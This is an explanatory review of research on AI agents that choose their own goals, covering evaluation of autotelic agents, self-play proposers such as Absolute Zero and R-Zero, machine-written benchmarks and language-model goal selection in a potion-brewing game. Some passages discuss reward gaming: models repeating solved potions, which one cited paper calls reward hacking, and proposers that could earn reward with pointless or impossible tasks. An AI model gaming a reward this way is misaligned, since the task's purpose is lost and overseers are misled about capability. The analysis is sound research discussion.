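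Pappalardo also varied what counted as a goal. In one version the agent tried to match the number of each kind of object in the world, and in the other it tried to reproduce an exact layout. On a later test of unlocking a door, the version that matched numbers earned 0.75 and the one that copied layouts earned 0.02. In a large empty room, the layout version did better on average (0.53 against 0.23), though these results varied a lot between runs. Both agents chose their own goals by the same rule, so the designer's definition of a goal largely determined whether they learned anything useful about doors.

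### How researchers judge these agents

Researchers usually evaluate an autotelic agent by holding some goals out of its training and measuring its success on them. IMAGINE's world, for example, has 256 achievable goals, and the social partner never mentions those in the test set, though the agent may still imagine them. Colas and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that such a test is biased towards the goals the experimenter considers relevant.

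This score also depends on the choice of goals, and the weights given to them can change it a great deal. Gaven and colleagues average success over the four feasible categories in Little-Zoo, so the 30 or so carnivore goals count for a quarter of the score. An agent that mastered only the other feasible goals would score 75%. It would score over 99% if every feasible goal had the same weight, as in the objective the researchers state at the start.

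Coverage measures how much of the world an agent explores, but it can still depend on such choices. A simple version counts the places the agent visits. But an agent can visit every corner of a room without learning to do anything there, so researchers often count meaningful events instead, and someone has to decide which events qualify. For IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues counted a list of "interesting" interactions, meaning those that a person might take to be deliberate. The list includes bringing water to furniture, which achieves nothing but looks planned.

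Transfer tests move the agent to a different setting. Zhang and colleagues gave the skills their robot had learned through play to an agent in another simulator, where average success rose from 40.3% to 49.1%. Success rose by 24 points for lifting with two arms, although the robot had practised with only one, and fell by four points for passing an object between two arms. On a physical robot, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80 attempts, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

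Researchers can also inspect an agent's learning path. In Little-Zoo, MAGELLAN moved from plants to herbivores soon after it began to make progress, while the simpler method stayed on one type of goal for much longer. Inspection can explain a score and reveal skills that no test covers, but it doesn't produce a ranking unless someone decides which paths are better.

### Are hidden goals a fair test?

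Testing an agent on goals it didn't choose can still show whether it chose its own goals well, provided that, as in AutumnBench, it doesn't know the test goals in advance and so can't prepare for them specifically. If it then beats an otherwise identical agent, its own activities must have taught it something useful.

In a test of this kind, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026, *Is this machine playing?*) left 13 agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents had no assigned task, although a file described them as curious and easily bored. They could move, jump and handle a few objects, and they kept written notes because their other memory was wiped every hour. Afterwards, the researchers gave them four new goals and compared them with 13 copies of the agent that had no experience of the island.

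One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible in an hour. The island starts with only 12 blocks, so building more than two towers requires discovering that throwing a rock hard creates new blocks. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the newcomers. Experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. The two groups did about equally well on a third goal, building the tallest tower.

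Editing the notes showed what the agents had learned. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, it built two towers instead of six and did no worse on the other goals. Another agent had wrongly concluded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers deleted that conclusion from its notes.

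This is strong evidence that unassigned activity can teach an agent useful things. It is weaker evidence that the agents chose their activities well, because the newcomers they were compared with had no experience, and thirty hours of random tasks might have taught the agents as much. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with random play tests that better, because both robots got the same number of rounds and differed in how the system chose their tasks.

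The defence also leaves open which hidden goals to use. Six of the island agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known was possible. One agent landed a block on the Spire in 60 seconds with this technique in its notes, and in 19 minutes without it. But the agent scored better at getting many objects onto the Spire when the technique was deleted from its notes, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. Whether the discovery made the agent more capable overall depends on how much weight each goal gets.

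When the hidden goals are drawn from a wider range, one odd goal is less likely to decide the result. Pappalardo set aside 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects for testing. Someone still has to define the range, and Hibbard's result on equal weights rules out including everything.

A hidden-goal test can miss some of what an agent does. In each of 25 consecutive hours, Agent 12 on the island checked its notes for what it had already drawn, then laid out a new figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat. It never learned to climb onto a platform. All four test goals involved building towers or getting objects onto the Spire, so Cloos and colleagues' scores reflect its failure to climb but not its drawings.

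## What happens when AI systems write the tasks?

MAGELLAN chose among goals that researchers had generated. In other systems, a language model writes new tasks, often together with the code that checks them. Such a system can keep producing tasks indefinitely, so it needs a way to select which ones to keep. Depending on the system, the selection may be based on a language model's judgment, a formula for difficulty or a person's decision.

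### A definition that includes an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The output is a series of "artifacts", which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or tasks. The observer studies the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. If ℓ(t, T) is the error to expect when predicting artifact T after seeing the first t, the two conditions are:

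- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose an engineering student has seen ten aircraft designs from such a system. The student's expected error is 4 for design 20 and 7 for design 30, so the designs are moving further from what the student knows. Once the student has seen 20 designs, the expected error for design 30 drops to 5, so studying the ten additional designs helped. If both patterns continue, the system is open-ended for this student.

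A television showing random noise fails the test because nothing is new once the observer has learned that every picture is noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails for the opposite reason, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Because the definition includes an observer, the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, which can't learn from the student's aircraft designs, and a superintelligent alien, which may find nothing new in them. One observer's verdict can also change over time. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually start to forget the early ones, and from then on, having read more articles no longer makes the next one easier to follow.

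The definition doesn't mention interest or value, and what counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures error. If a system produces planes with increasingly strange wings, all painted white, an observer who scores only predictions about paint will find it dull. Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer "a free parameter of great importance" and give priority to human observers. They also require the error measure to be fixed before the observer knows anything about the system. This stops an observer from ignoring the artifacts and inventing more interesting ones, but someone still has to choose the measure, much as someone has to choose the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula.

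A system can also be open-ended without changing its goal. One of the paper's main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, but its goal was always to win at Go. An open-ended system doesn't have to produce anything worthwhile either, since one that wrote ever more ingenious scams could meet both conditions.

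### Asking a language model what is interesting

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) described an early system of this kind, which invented obstacle courses and trained simulated two-legged walkers on them at the same time. POET kept courses that were hard enough to challenge the walkers but not hopeless, and it solved some courses that walkers trained on those courses alone could not. The courses contained only gaps, stumps and rough ground, so a rule about difficulty was enough to keep the tasks sensible.

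When a system can write any task, a rule that accepts every new and learnable task accepts too many. A robot that has learned to kick a ball into a goal could practise forever with the goal moved a few centimetres left or right, because each position counts as a new, learnable task. *OMNI*, a 2023 paper, calls the inability to measure which tasks are interesting an "Achilles Heel" of the field and proposes asking a language model to judge.

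*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to tasks written in code. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its simulated robot has mastered or failed. To make a new task, it picks an old one at random, finds the most similar tasks in the archive and shows them to a language model, which describes a new task in words. The system then turns the description into a Python program that simulates the world, sets the reward and determines when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to five tries to fix it.

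Next, in a separate check, a language model compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new, which can mean novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. If it isn't, the system discards it. Otherwise the robot trains on the task, and the system adds the result to the archive.

The system generates goals in the full sense, because it writes both the aim and the reward function. With the same ball and moving target, it can write one task that rewards the robot for hitting the target with the ball and another that penalises the robot if the ball touches the target.

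Faldor and colleagues' method, like LMA3, relies on what a language model has learned from human text, which makes the model the observer in Hughes and colleagues' terms. Faldor and colleagues add that earlier attempts to define what is interesting went wrong once a system optimised for the definition, and that judging an idea is often easier than having a good one.

The check should catch near-copies because it looks at the most similar tasks. It is less suited to catching tasks that are new but pointless, such as pushing a box in a circle while facing north, because "interesting" can mean novel or worthwhile, and a task can pass on novelty alone. The models that propose and judge the tasks also learned from similar text, so they may share blind spots.

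### Rewarding a proposer for difficulty

Another approach uses a formula. In self-play for language models, a proposer writes problems, a solver tries to answer them, and both learn from the results. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles and restricts it to problems about short computer programs. If a program doubles a number and adds 3, the solver might have to predict the output for the input 5, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

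Python decides whether a problem is valid. It runs the proposed program to see that it works, blocks packages that could do damage and runs the program twice to check that the output stays the same. The solver then makes several attempts. If s is its success rate, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a model, a "challenger" that writes mathematics questions and a solver. Before a penalty for repetition, the challenger's reward is

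r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

where p plays the part of the success rate. The table compares the two formulas.

| Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty receive the most. With ten attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.9 and a task solved five times gets 0.5. R-Zero's formula does give the highest reward to tasks of moderate difficulty.

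Neither formula depends on what the task is for. A proposer could write one program that divides a hospital's night shifts fairly and another that reverses a word and deletes every third letter. If the solver succeeds at each a quarter of the time, both earn 0.75 in Absolute Zero. Both formulas can also reward tasks that teach nothing, like the intermediate-difficulty rule that had a robot practise coin tosses. A program might scramble a long number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is odd or even. The program would still pass Python's checks and earn the proposer about 0.5 in Absolute Zero.

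Another problem with R-Zero is that it has no equivalent of Python to supply the right answer. The solver answers each question ten times, the system treats the most common answer as correct, and p is the share of answers that match it. Suppose the right answer is 15, but the solver answers 12 five times, 15 once and four other numbers once each. Then p is 0.5, the challenger gets the full reward, and the next round of training rewards the solver for answering 12.

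To reduce such errors, R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers to 200 questions from each of three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed were always right. The share of correct majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third, because the questions had become harder.

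To discourage trivial variations, the repetition penalty groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the score of every question in that group. If 20 of 100 questions are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.2. Without the penalty, one model's average on mathematics tests fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty compares wording, so a challenger could still ask for the same calculation in different words.

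Despite these weaknesses, both methods work. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 without training it on any problems written by people. The best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems averaged 48.6. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to more than 13 with 14 billion.

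Training on R-Zero's machine-written questions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. The same model averaged 50.6 when trained on human-written problems, so the machine-written questions were nearly as useful. R-Zero also raised the model's score on general reasoning tests from 26.3 to 31.2, although the paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.5 points.

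Some of the improvement does not come from the reward formula. When an untrained challenger wrote the questions, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 45.0, so training the challenger added about five points. For a model twice the size, training the challenger added only 1.6 points. After a fourth round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average dropped from 49.1 to 46.5, and models smaller than that peaked earlier.

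These results are good evidence that difficulty is a useful guide to what a model should practise. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can tell which tasks matter, because people had already decided that. The researchers limited the proposers to programs and mathematics, then judged the solvers on benchmarks that people had written.

Later work has started to add other signals. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero to train a model that answers questions about images, and finds uncertainty "an indirect and often unreliable proxy" for learning when to use tools. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the challenger and the solver, so the method can cover tasks without checkable answers. The judge relies on predefined preference pairs, in which one answer counts as better than the other, so the system still depends on outside choices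 about quality.

### When a model writes the test

The same techniques can produce tests instead of training exercises. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, which can be the same model. The scientist writes instructions and a scoring rule, adjusts the difficulty to the subject and discards tasks too close to earlier ones. If a task has no single correct answer, GPT-4o grades the response.

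With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 sufficiently new tasks, at about 10 cents each. They ranged from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two steps but didn't replace "dog". A person writing a benchmark might well not think to test something so easy.

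The scientist model determines what gets tested, so changing the scientist changes the test. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o. Many were more abstract and creative, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. If every task counts equally, changing the scientist also changes how much each goal counts, even though no person has decided that invented languages should count for more.

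Lu and colleagues asked people to review the tasks GPT-4o had written for itself. The reviewers considered 92.2% clear and valid, which would leave roughly 100 faulty tasks among the 1,330. They mostly agreed with the automatic grades, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic grades were slightly too generous, and agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks, where a tester most needs reliable grades.

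A broken task can look like a discovery. Lu and colleagues highlight GPT-4o's answer to a puzzle about identifying a solid from three views as a surprising success. Read literally, the front view shows a 4-unit-high square topped by a 3-unit-high triangle, for a total of 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no object fits both. GPT-4o answered that the solid was a square pyramid, 3 units from base to apex and 5 units high overall, and the paper presents this as good spatial reasoning.

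The reviewers judged whether each task was coherent, how hard it was and whether the answer was right, but nobody asked them whether the ability was worth measuring. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method alongside existing tests. That seems right, because the method is good at finding things that designers overlooked but cannot rank them by importance.

AutoBenchmark comes closer to testing a model's judgement about what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for AI agents that do research. Each benchmark had ten tasks, and the model revised it over ten rounds. After each round, Muse Spark and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer, attempted the tasks, and their scores showed how hard the benchmark was.

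A model rewarded only for low scores could write impossible tasks. To prevent this, the model that wrote the tasks had to score at least 0.9 with its own solution before other models attempted them. Muse Spark, acting as a judge, then rejected any version that failed on validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness or overall quality. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 also took the tests, but their results were not shared with the model that wrote them. This was meant to show whether a benchmark was hard in general or only for the models it was tuned against.

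The experimenters varied how much direction a person gave the model. With the least direction, the model chose its own subject. In the next setting, a person stated the aim in one sentence. In the most detailed setting, a person wrote a full specification and selected the source material. The table gives the scores for Rebuttal Bench, a benchmark on whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer really answers the criticism. Lower scores mean a harder test.

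| Direction from a person | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model chose the subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Detailed direction roughly halved the scores of three of the models. One sentence of direction made almost no difference to the scores of Muse Glimmer and Nemotron, but it lowered Claude Opus 5's score by about 15 points. On Graveyard Bench, which tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

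Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in deciding what to build, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. If the model's main weakness were choosing a poor goal, giving it a good one should have helped a lot, yet the large gains came when a person also explained how to build the benchmark and supplied the sources. The experiment doesn't separate those two kinds of help. The setting without direction is also a weak baseline, because it was a single run on a different subject.

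A third benchmark supports the same conclusion. SilentTrain Bench tests whether models can repair faults that make AI training worse without causing an error message. After five rounds the AI system writing the tasks was making little progress, so the researchers split the run in two. In one branch a person gave it three instructions about how to build the tasks: use jobs that take hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade the repaired program by its behaviour. These instructions improved the test without changing its aim, and Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 in that branch, compared with 88.1 in the other.

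The AI judge caught a benchmark whose supporting files gave away the answers, tasks based on textbook bugs that the solvers had probably memorised, and a citation to a book chapter for which the author had saved only a university home page. Scores alone would not have revealed these faults, since leaked answers and easy questions both raise scores. One version of Rebuttal Bench had the lowest score so far, but the judge rejected it because it failed on feasibility.

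The judge approved the benchmark that Muse Spark designed without help, including on usefulness, but Claude Opus 5 then scored 98% on it. A test on which a leading model gets nearly everything right is of little use for finding that model's limits. Difficult tasks aren't necessarily worthwhile either. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the choice of which problems are meaningful "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

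The benchmarks with detailed direction were also much harder for the two models whose results the author never saw, which suggests that the difficulty didn't come only from tuning to particular models. On Rebuttal Bench, however, Claude Opus 5 outscored Muse Spark by 22 points, compared with 8 points on the benchmark without direction. Claude Opus 5 may be better at this kind of task, or some of the difficulty may have been specific to Muse Spark.

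### Asking people to rate machine-made goals

Another way to judge generated goals is to show them to people who don't know where they came from. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, first asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. They collected 98 games, such as throwing balls into a bin, translated each into a short program that awards points, and then built a system to write more of these programs.

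The system needed a rule for what makes a good game. Davidson and colleagues made thousands of damaged versions of the human games by randomly replacing parts of their programs, then trained a scoring function to tell the originals from the damaged ones. The generator changes and recombines games, and keeps the highest-scoring game of each type so that its collection isn't all variations on one idea. It can produce new types of games as well as types that people had already invented.

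Davidson and colleagues asked 100 other people to rate both kinds of generated game alongside the human games. Ratings for generated games of a familiar type did not differ significantly from those for the human games on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human they seemed. Games of new types were rated harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like than the human ones. Their parts often made sense separately but not together. For example, one game combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no obvious reason.

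The scoring function had learned to recognise typical games. A higher score predicted that people would find a game easier to understand and more fun, but also less creative. A system that always chose the top-scoring goal would therefore produce pleasant but rather ordinary games. This is a risk for any judge trained on existing human goals, including a language model asked what is interesting, because an unfamiliar goal may score badly whether it is incoherent or original.

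People's ratings are a more direct check than a model's assessment, but they don't give a single standard. The raters didn't agree much with one another, so a game with a middling average may have delighted some people and bored others. An evaluator who wants one score for each goal still has to decide whose ratings to count and whether fun matters more than creativity.

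## What do language models do when they may choose the goal?

Systems that ask a language model which tasks are interesting rely on the model to have learned human taste from human text. Researchers can test whether it has by giving people and models the same free choice of goals and comparing what they pick. The most detailed experiment of this kind uses a game about brewing potions.

### Six potions and a surprise test

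In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) asked 175 university students to play alchemists. On each turn, a player picks one of six potions and adds ingredients to a cauldron in some order. If the recipe is right, a flask fills up. Four of the potions need two of the four ingredients, which allows 12 sequences. The other two need all four, which allows 24. Some recipes overlap; for example, one of the long recipes consists of two short ones, one after the other.

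The game starts with 12 practice turns in which the computer assigns the potions. The player then has 144 turns to make whichever potions they like. The game ends with an unannounced test in which the computer assigns each potion four times and gives no feedback.

The test is necessary because a player's score during the game depends on which potions they choose. A player who finds one recipe and repeats it will succeed nearly every time but know only one of the six, while a player who works through all six will fail often but learn more. On the test everyone must make the same potions, so the score measures what they learned, whatever they chose earlier.

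To measure how evenly players spread their choices, the researchers used entropy,

H = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. A player who always picks the same potion has an entropy of 0, and one who picks all six equally often has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. Picking one potion 140 times and another four times gives 0.13.

People made the potion they had chosen on 40% of their turns, scored 0.64 on the test and had an average entropy of 1.67, close to the maximum. Many stayed with one potion until they had solved it, then moved on to the next. Some who knew all six went through them again for practice.

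People also seemed to notice progress that their results didn't yet show. Ordinary learning progress is zero until the first success, but every failed sequence still rules out one possibility, as with a combination lock. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues therefore define latent learning progress for an unsolved potion as

1 − (sequences tried / sequences possible),

which drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe. After nine different failures with a two-ingredient potion, it is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. People tended to choose potions that they had rarely made successfully and that had few sequences left to try. A rule combining those two tendencies explained their choices much better than one based on ordinary learning progress.

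### Five models play the game

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, ran five language models through a text version of the game 50 times each. One of them, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments to help it predict human behaviour. In each prompt, the researchers explained the rules, listed what had happened on every earlier turn and asked which potion the model would like to create.

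| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success while learning | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Success on the test | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
| Same potion as last turn | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Share of two-ingredient potions | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

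GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did much better than people while learning and much worse on the test, because they kept making potions they had already solved. GPT-5 averaged 0.22 on the test, which is what a player would average by knowing one two-ingredient recipe and guessing at the other five.

A very high score during learning is a sign of narrow choices. Consider a player who tries sequences methodically, never repeats a failed one, learns all six recipes and practises them until the end. If the player didn't notice that some recipes overlap, it would average about 0.76 during learning and score 1.00 on the test. GPT-5 averaged 0.87 during learning because it skipped most of the failures that come with learning new recipes.

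Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to that methodical player and easily beat people on the test. It repeated potions about as often as people did, and its entropy was only slightly lower. But its runs were much more alike than people were, with a standard deviation in test scores of 0.03, compared with 0.32 for people. The researchers ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and mention no such limit for Gemini, so some of the gap between the two models may come from how much reasoning each could do before choosing.

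Claude Sonnet 4.5's average is misleading. Its share of two-ingredient potions was 0.62, almost exactly the human share, but in all 50 runs its favourite potion was the first on the list, and it usually kept choosing that potion without ever finding the recipe. Most runs therefore consisted almost entirely of either easy or hard potions, probably depending on which came first. Centaur spread its choices widely, as people do, but learned very little from them.

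### Changing the prompt and the game

Molinaro and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models behave more like people. In one, they asked three models to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. Reasoning made GPT-5 better at its chosen potion but even less likely to try another. Its success while learning rose to 0.99 and its test score to 0.32, while its entropy fell to 0.04. Qwen3 32B tried a somewhat wider range of potions, and its test score doubled to 0.38. Gemini got every test question right.

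Telling the models to act as students earning course credit made little difference to GPT-5, which scored 0.23 on the test. Gemini became more orderly than people, cycling through the full set of potions about ten times per run, while people did so twice.

In another version, the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "tuck" and "arch". The paper concludes that wording had little effect. This is true of the overall gap between models and people, but some individual models changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success while learning rose from 0.07 with potions to 0.45 with acrobatic moves, so its failure with the potions wasn't simply a lack of ability. Its success was only 0.17 when invented words such as "dax" replaced the potions. Gemini's entropy dropped from 1.51 with potions to 1.02 with acrobatic moves.

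Random sampling can also affect how varied a model's output is. When the researchers set the randomness to zero, Centaur's entropy fell from 1.41 to 0.01, so its apparently human variety had come from the sampling setting.

The researchers also used a fishing game from an earlier psychology study. The player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish, and switching to a different animal empties the current net. The amounts on offer keep changing, so switching is sometimes the better choice. People tend to stick with their first choice for too long. GPT-5 did so even more and filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with 38.6 for people. Gemini resembled people and filled 39.0, although its training data may have included the original study's data. Centaur switched too readily and filled only 20.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs. In this game the researchers told the models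 to score as many points as possible, so sticking with a bad choice is clearly a mistake.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 play the original potion game in a web browser, with the same instructions as people. It scored 0.27 while learning and 0.18 on the test, with an entropy of 0.30. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat potions whether or not it had succeeded with them. The text format therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between the models and people, though GPT-5.4 may have had trouble reading the screen.

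Newer models have replaced all of these, and nobody seems to have published a replication on the leading models of late 2026. The results are good evidence about how a group of mostly 2025 models behaved, but they may be weak evidence about current ones.

### Is repeating a solved potion a mistake?

Molinaro and colleagues call what GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did "reward hacking", which usually means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. But the prompt didn't give the models a purpose to defeat. It described a game in which "you create potions by combining ingredients" and didn't mention learning. If the aim was to create potions, GPT-5 did very well, making about 125 in 144 turns, compared with about 58 for the average person. It looks worse on the test because the experimenters decided to count all six recipes equally.

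Nobody told the people to learn the recipes either, and they got no bonus for it, but most of them tried anyway. So people and these models really do differ, even if the difference isn't a failure by the models.

However, the two groups were in slightly different positions. The students knew they were in a 35-minute study that required their full attention. They read in their instructions that the game would become clearer as they kept trying, and that they were welcome to repeat a potion or choose a different one. The models' text prompt contained neither remark. The models also had a written record of every recipe they had found, so they had less reason to practise. GPT-5.4 read the same instructions as people, so its results suggest that the instructions aren't the whole explanation.

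Some people behaved like GPT-5. When Molinaro, Colas and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups, the smallest had eight people, who kept returning to a few potions they could already make. They averaged 0.67 while learning and 0.46 on the test, while the largest group, of 75 people, averaged 0.59 and 0.86.

A further experiment would be to tell the models in advance that they will have to make all six potions. If GPT-5 then learned them all, its low test score would reflect a propensity. If it still repeated one potion, the problem would look more like a missing capability. None of the published versions of the prompt includes this information.

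The results give only indirect reason for caution about using a language model as a stand-in for human curiosity. OMNI-EPIC, for instance, explicitly asks a model whether a task is interestingly new. A model might answer that question well and still make the same potion 140 times when nobody asks it for anything interesting.

### Choosing between tasks on a list

Developers have also started to report which tasks their models prefer. They do this in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. They usually show a model two tasks, ask it to choose one, and repeat this with many pairs to produce a ranking.

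Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 choose between tasks in 2025. According to *do llms have stable preferences*, a LessWrong post that builds on the work, the model's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. It had a weaker preference for tasks that let it write whatever it liked, and a weak one for easy tasks over hard ones. Its choices had no measurable connection with a task's subject, such as science or the arts.

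For its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested which of 3,600 artificial tasks models chose. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of that part of the card, reports that helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the models' choices. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. The model was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that involve more complexity and independent exploration.

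The two cards suggest that a dislike of harmful tasks carries over from one model to the next, but that the attitude to difficulty can reverse within about a year. The task sets differed, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so these choices may mostly show that the training worked.

A model's own account of its preferences is harder to interpret. *Section 5*, from the same online summary, says that leading questions swayed Mythos Preview's answers about itself less than they swayed those of earlier models. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that another 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.7, answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. Such training would also make answers more stable, so stability alone doesn't show that a preference is more than a learned reply.

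In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Suppose a model would rather cure a disease than plant a forest, and plant a forest than build a library, but would rather build the library than cure the disease. No consistent set of values could explain those choices. If a model's choices are consistent, researchers can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that such utilities fit the choices of more capable models better.

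This is evidence of consistency across many questions, which the potion game doesn't test. But the researchers wrote the outcomes, and the models only had to say which they preferred. The order of the options matters too. If an evaluator always listed the same outcome first, a model with Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of picking the first potion would appear to have firm preferences, but swapping the order would show that it had none.

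A model's choices from a list can also be a poor predictor of what it does without one. Claude Opus 4 favoured tasks such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter for disaster areas. Yet when Anthropic let copies of the model talk freely to each other, the conversations often drifted into what the model's system card calls "spiritual bliss".

### Agents left without instructions

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed the list and ran six models three times each, with ten rounds per run. In the prompt, Szeider told the models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could store notes and send messages to a human operator but couldn't run code.

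Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set up a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, then invented a search method in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a program to test the method and found four bugs by working through the code in its notes. In four runs the agent designed experiments on itself, such as predicting its own next action. In the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

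GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time. If the model made no difference, this much agreement would occur less than 5% of the time. But Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs, and kept the randomness in the models' output close to zero, which tends to make runs more alike. Even so, Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each of its three runs.

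The setup probably encouraged introspection. The prompt described the agent as "task-free" and "designed for continuous exploration", and gave it little to explore besides its own notes and the operator's replies. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then spent most of the run studying emergence and itself.

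A prompt can also discourage agents from choosing goals. In *OpenLife* (2026), a group of agents lived alongside people on the chat service Discord. The software's default prompt described each agent as a personal assistant and included the words "You have no independent goals". The agents rarely started anything themselves, and the researchers removed that instruction. They later made other changes, including a basic income of $15 a day, so it is hard to attribute any later difference in behaviour to the prompt alone.

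Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, separated the effects of prompt and surroundings more carefully. They gave ten models, mostly small or old, the files of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems to find, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Three of the prompts set no task, and one of these was "Do what you want." A fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

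When given no task, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs, though they read the records in only half. Another prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", barely changed the behaviour of the nine models that had also taken the earlier tests. They mentioned at least one of the planted problems in 59% of runs and worked on one in 3.1%.

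This may be a decision to wait rather than a failure to choose. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one. That figure was 1.2% when the agent got the same prompts in an empty folder. An agent that finds a hospital's staffing records may have good reason to wait before changing them.

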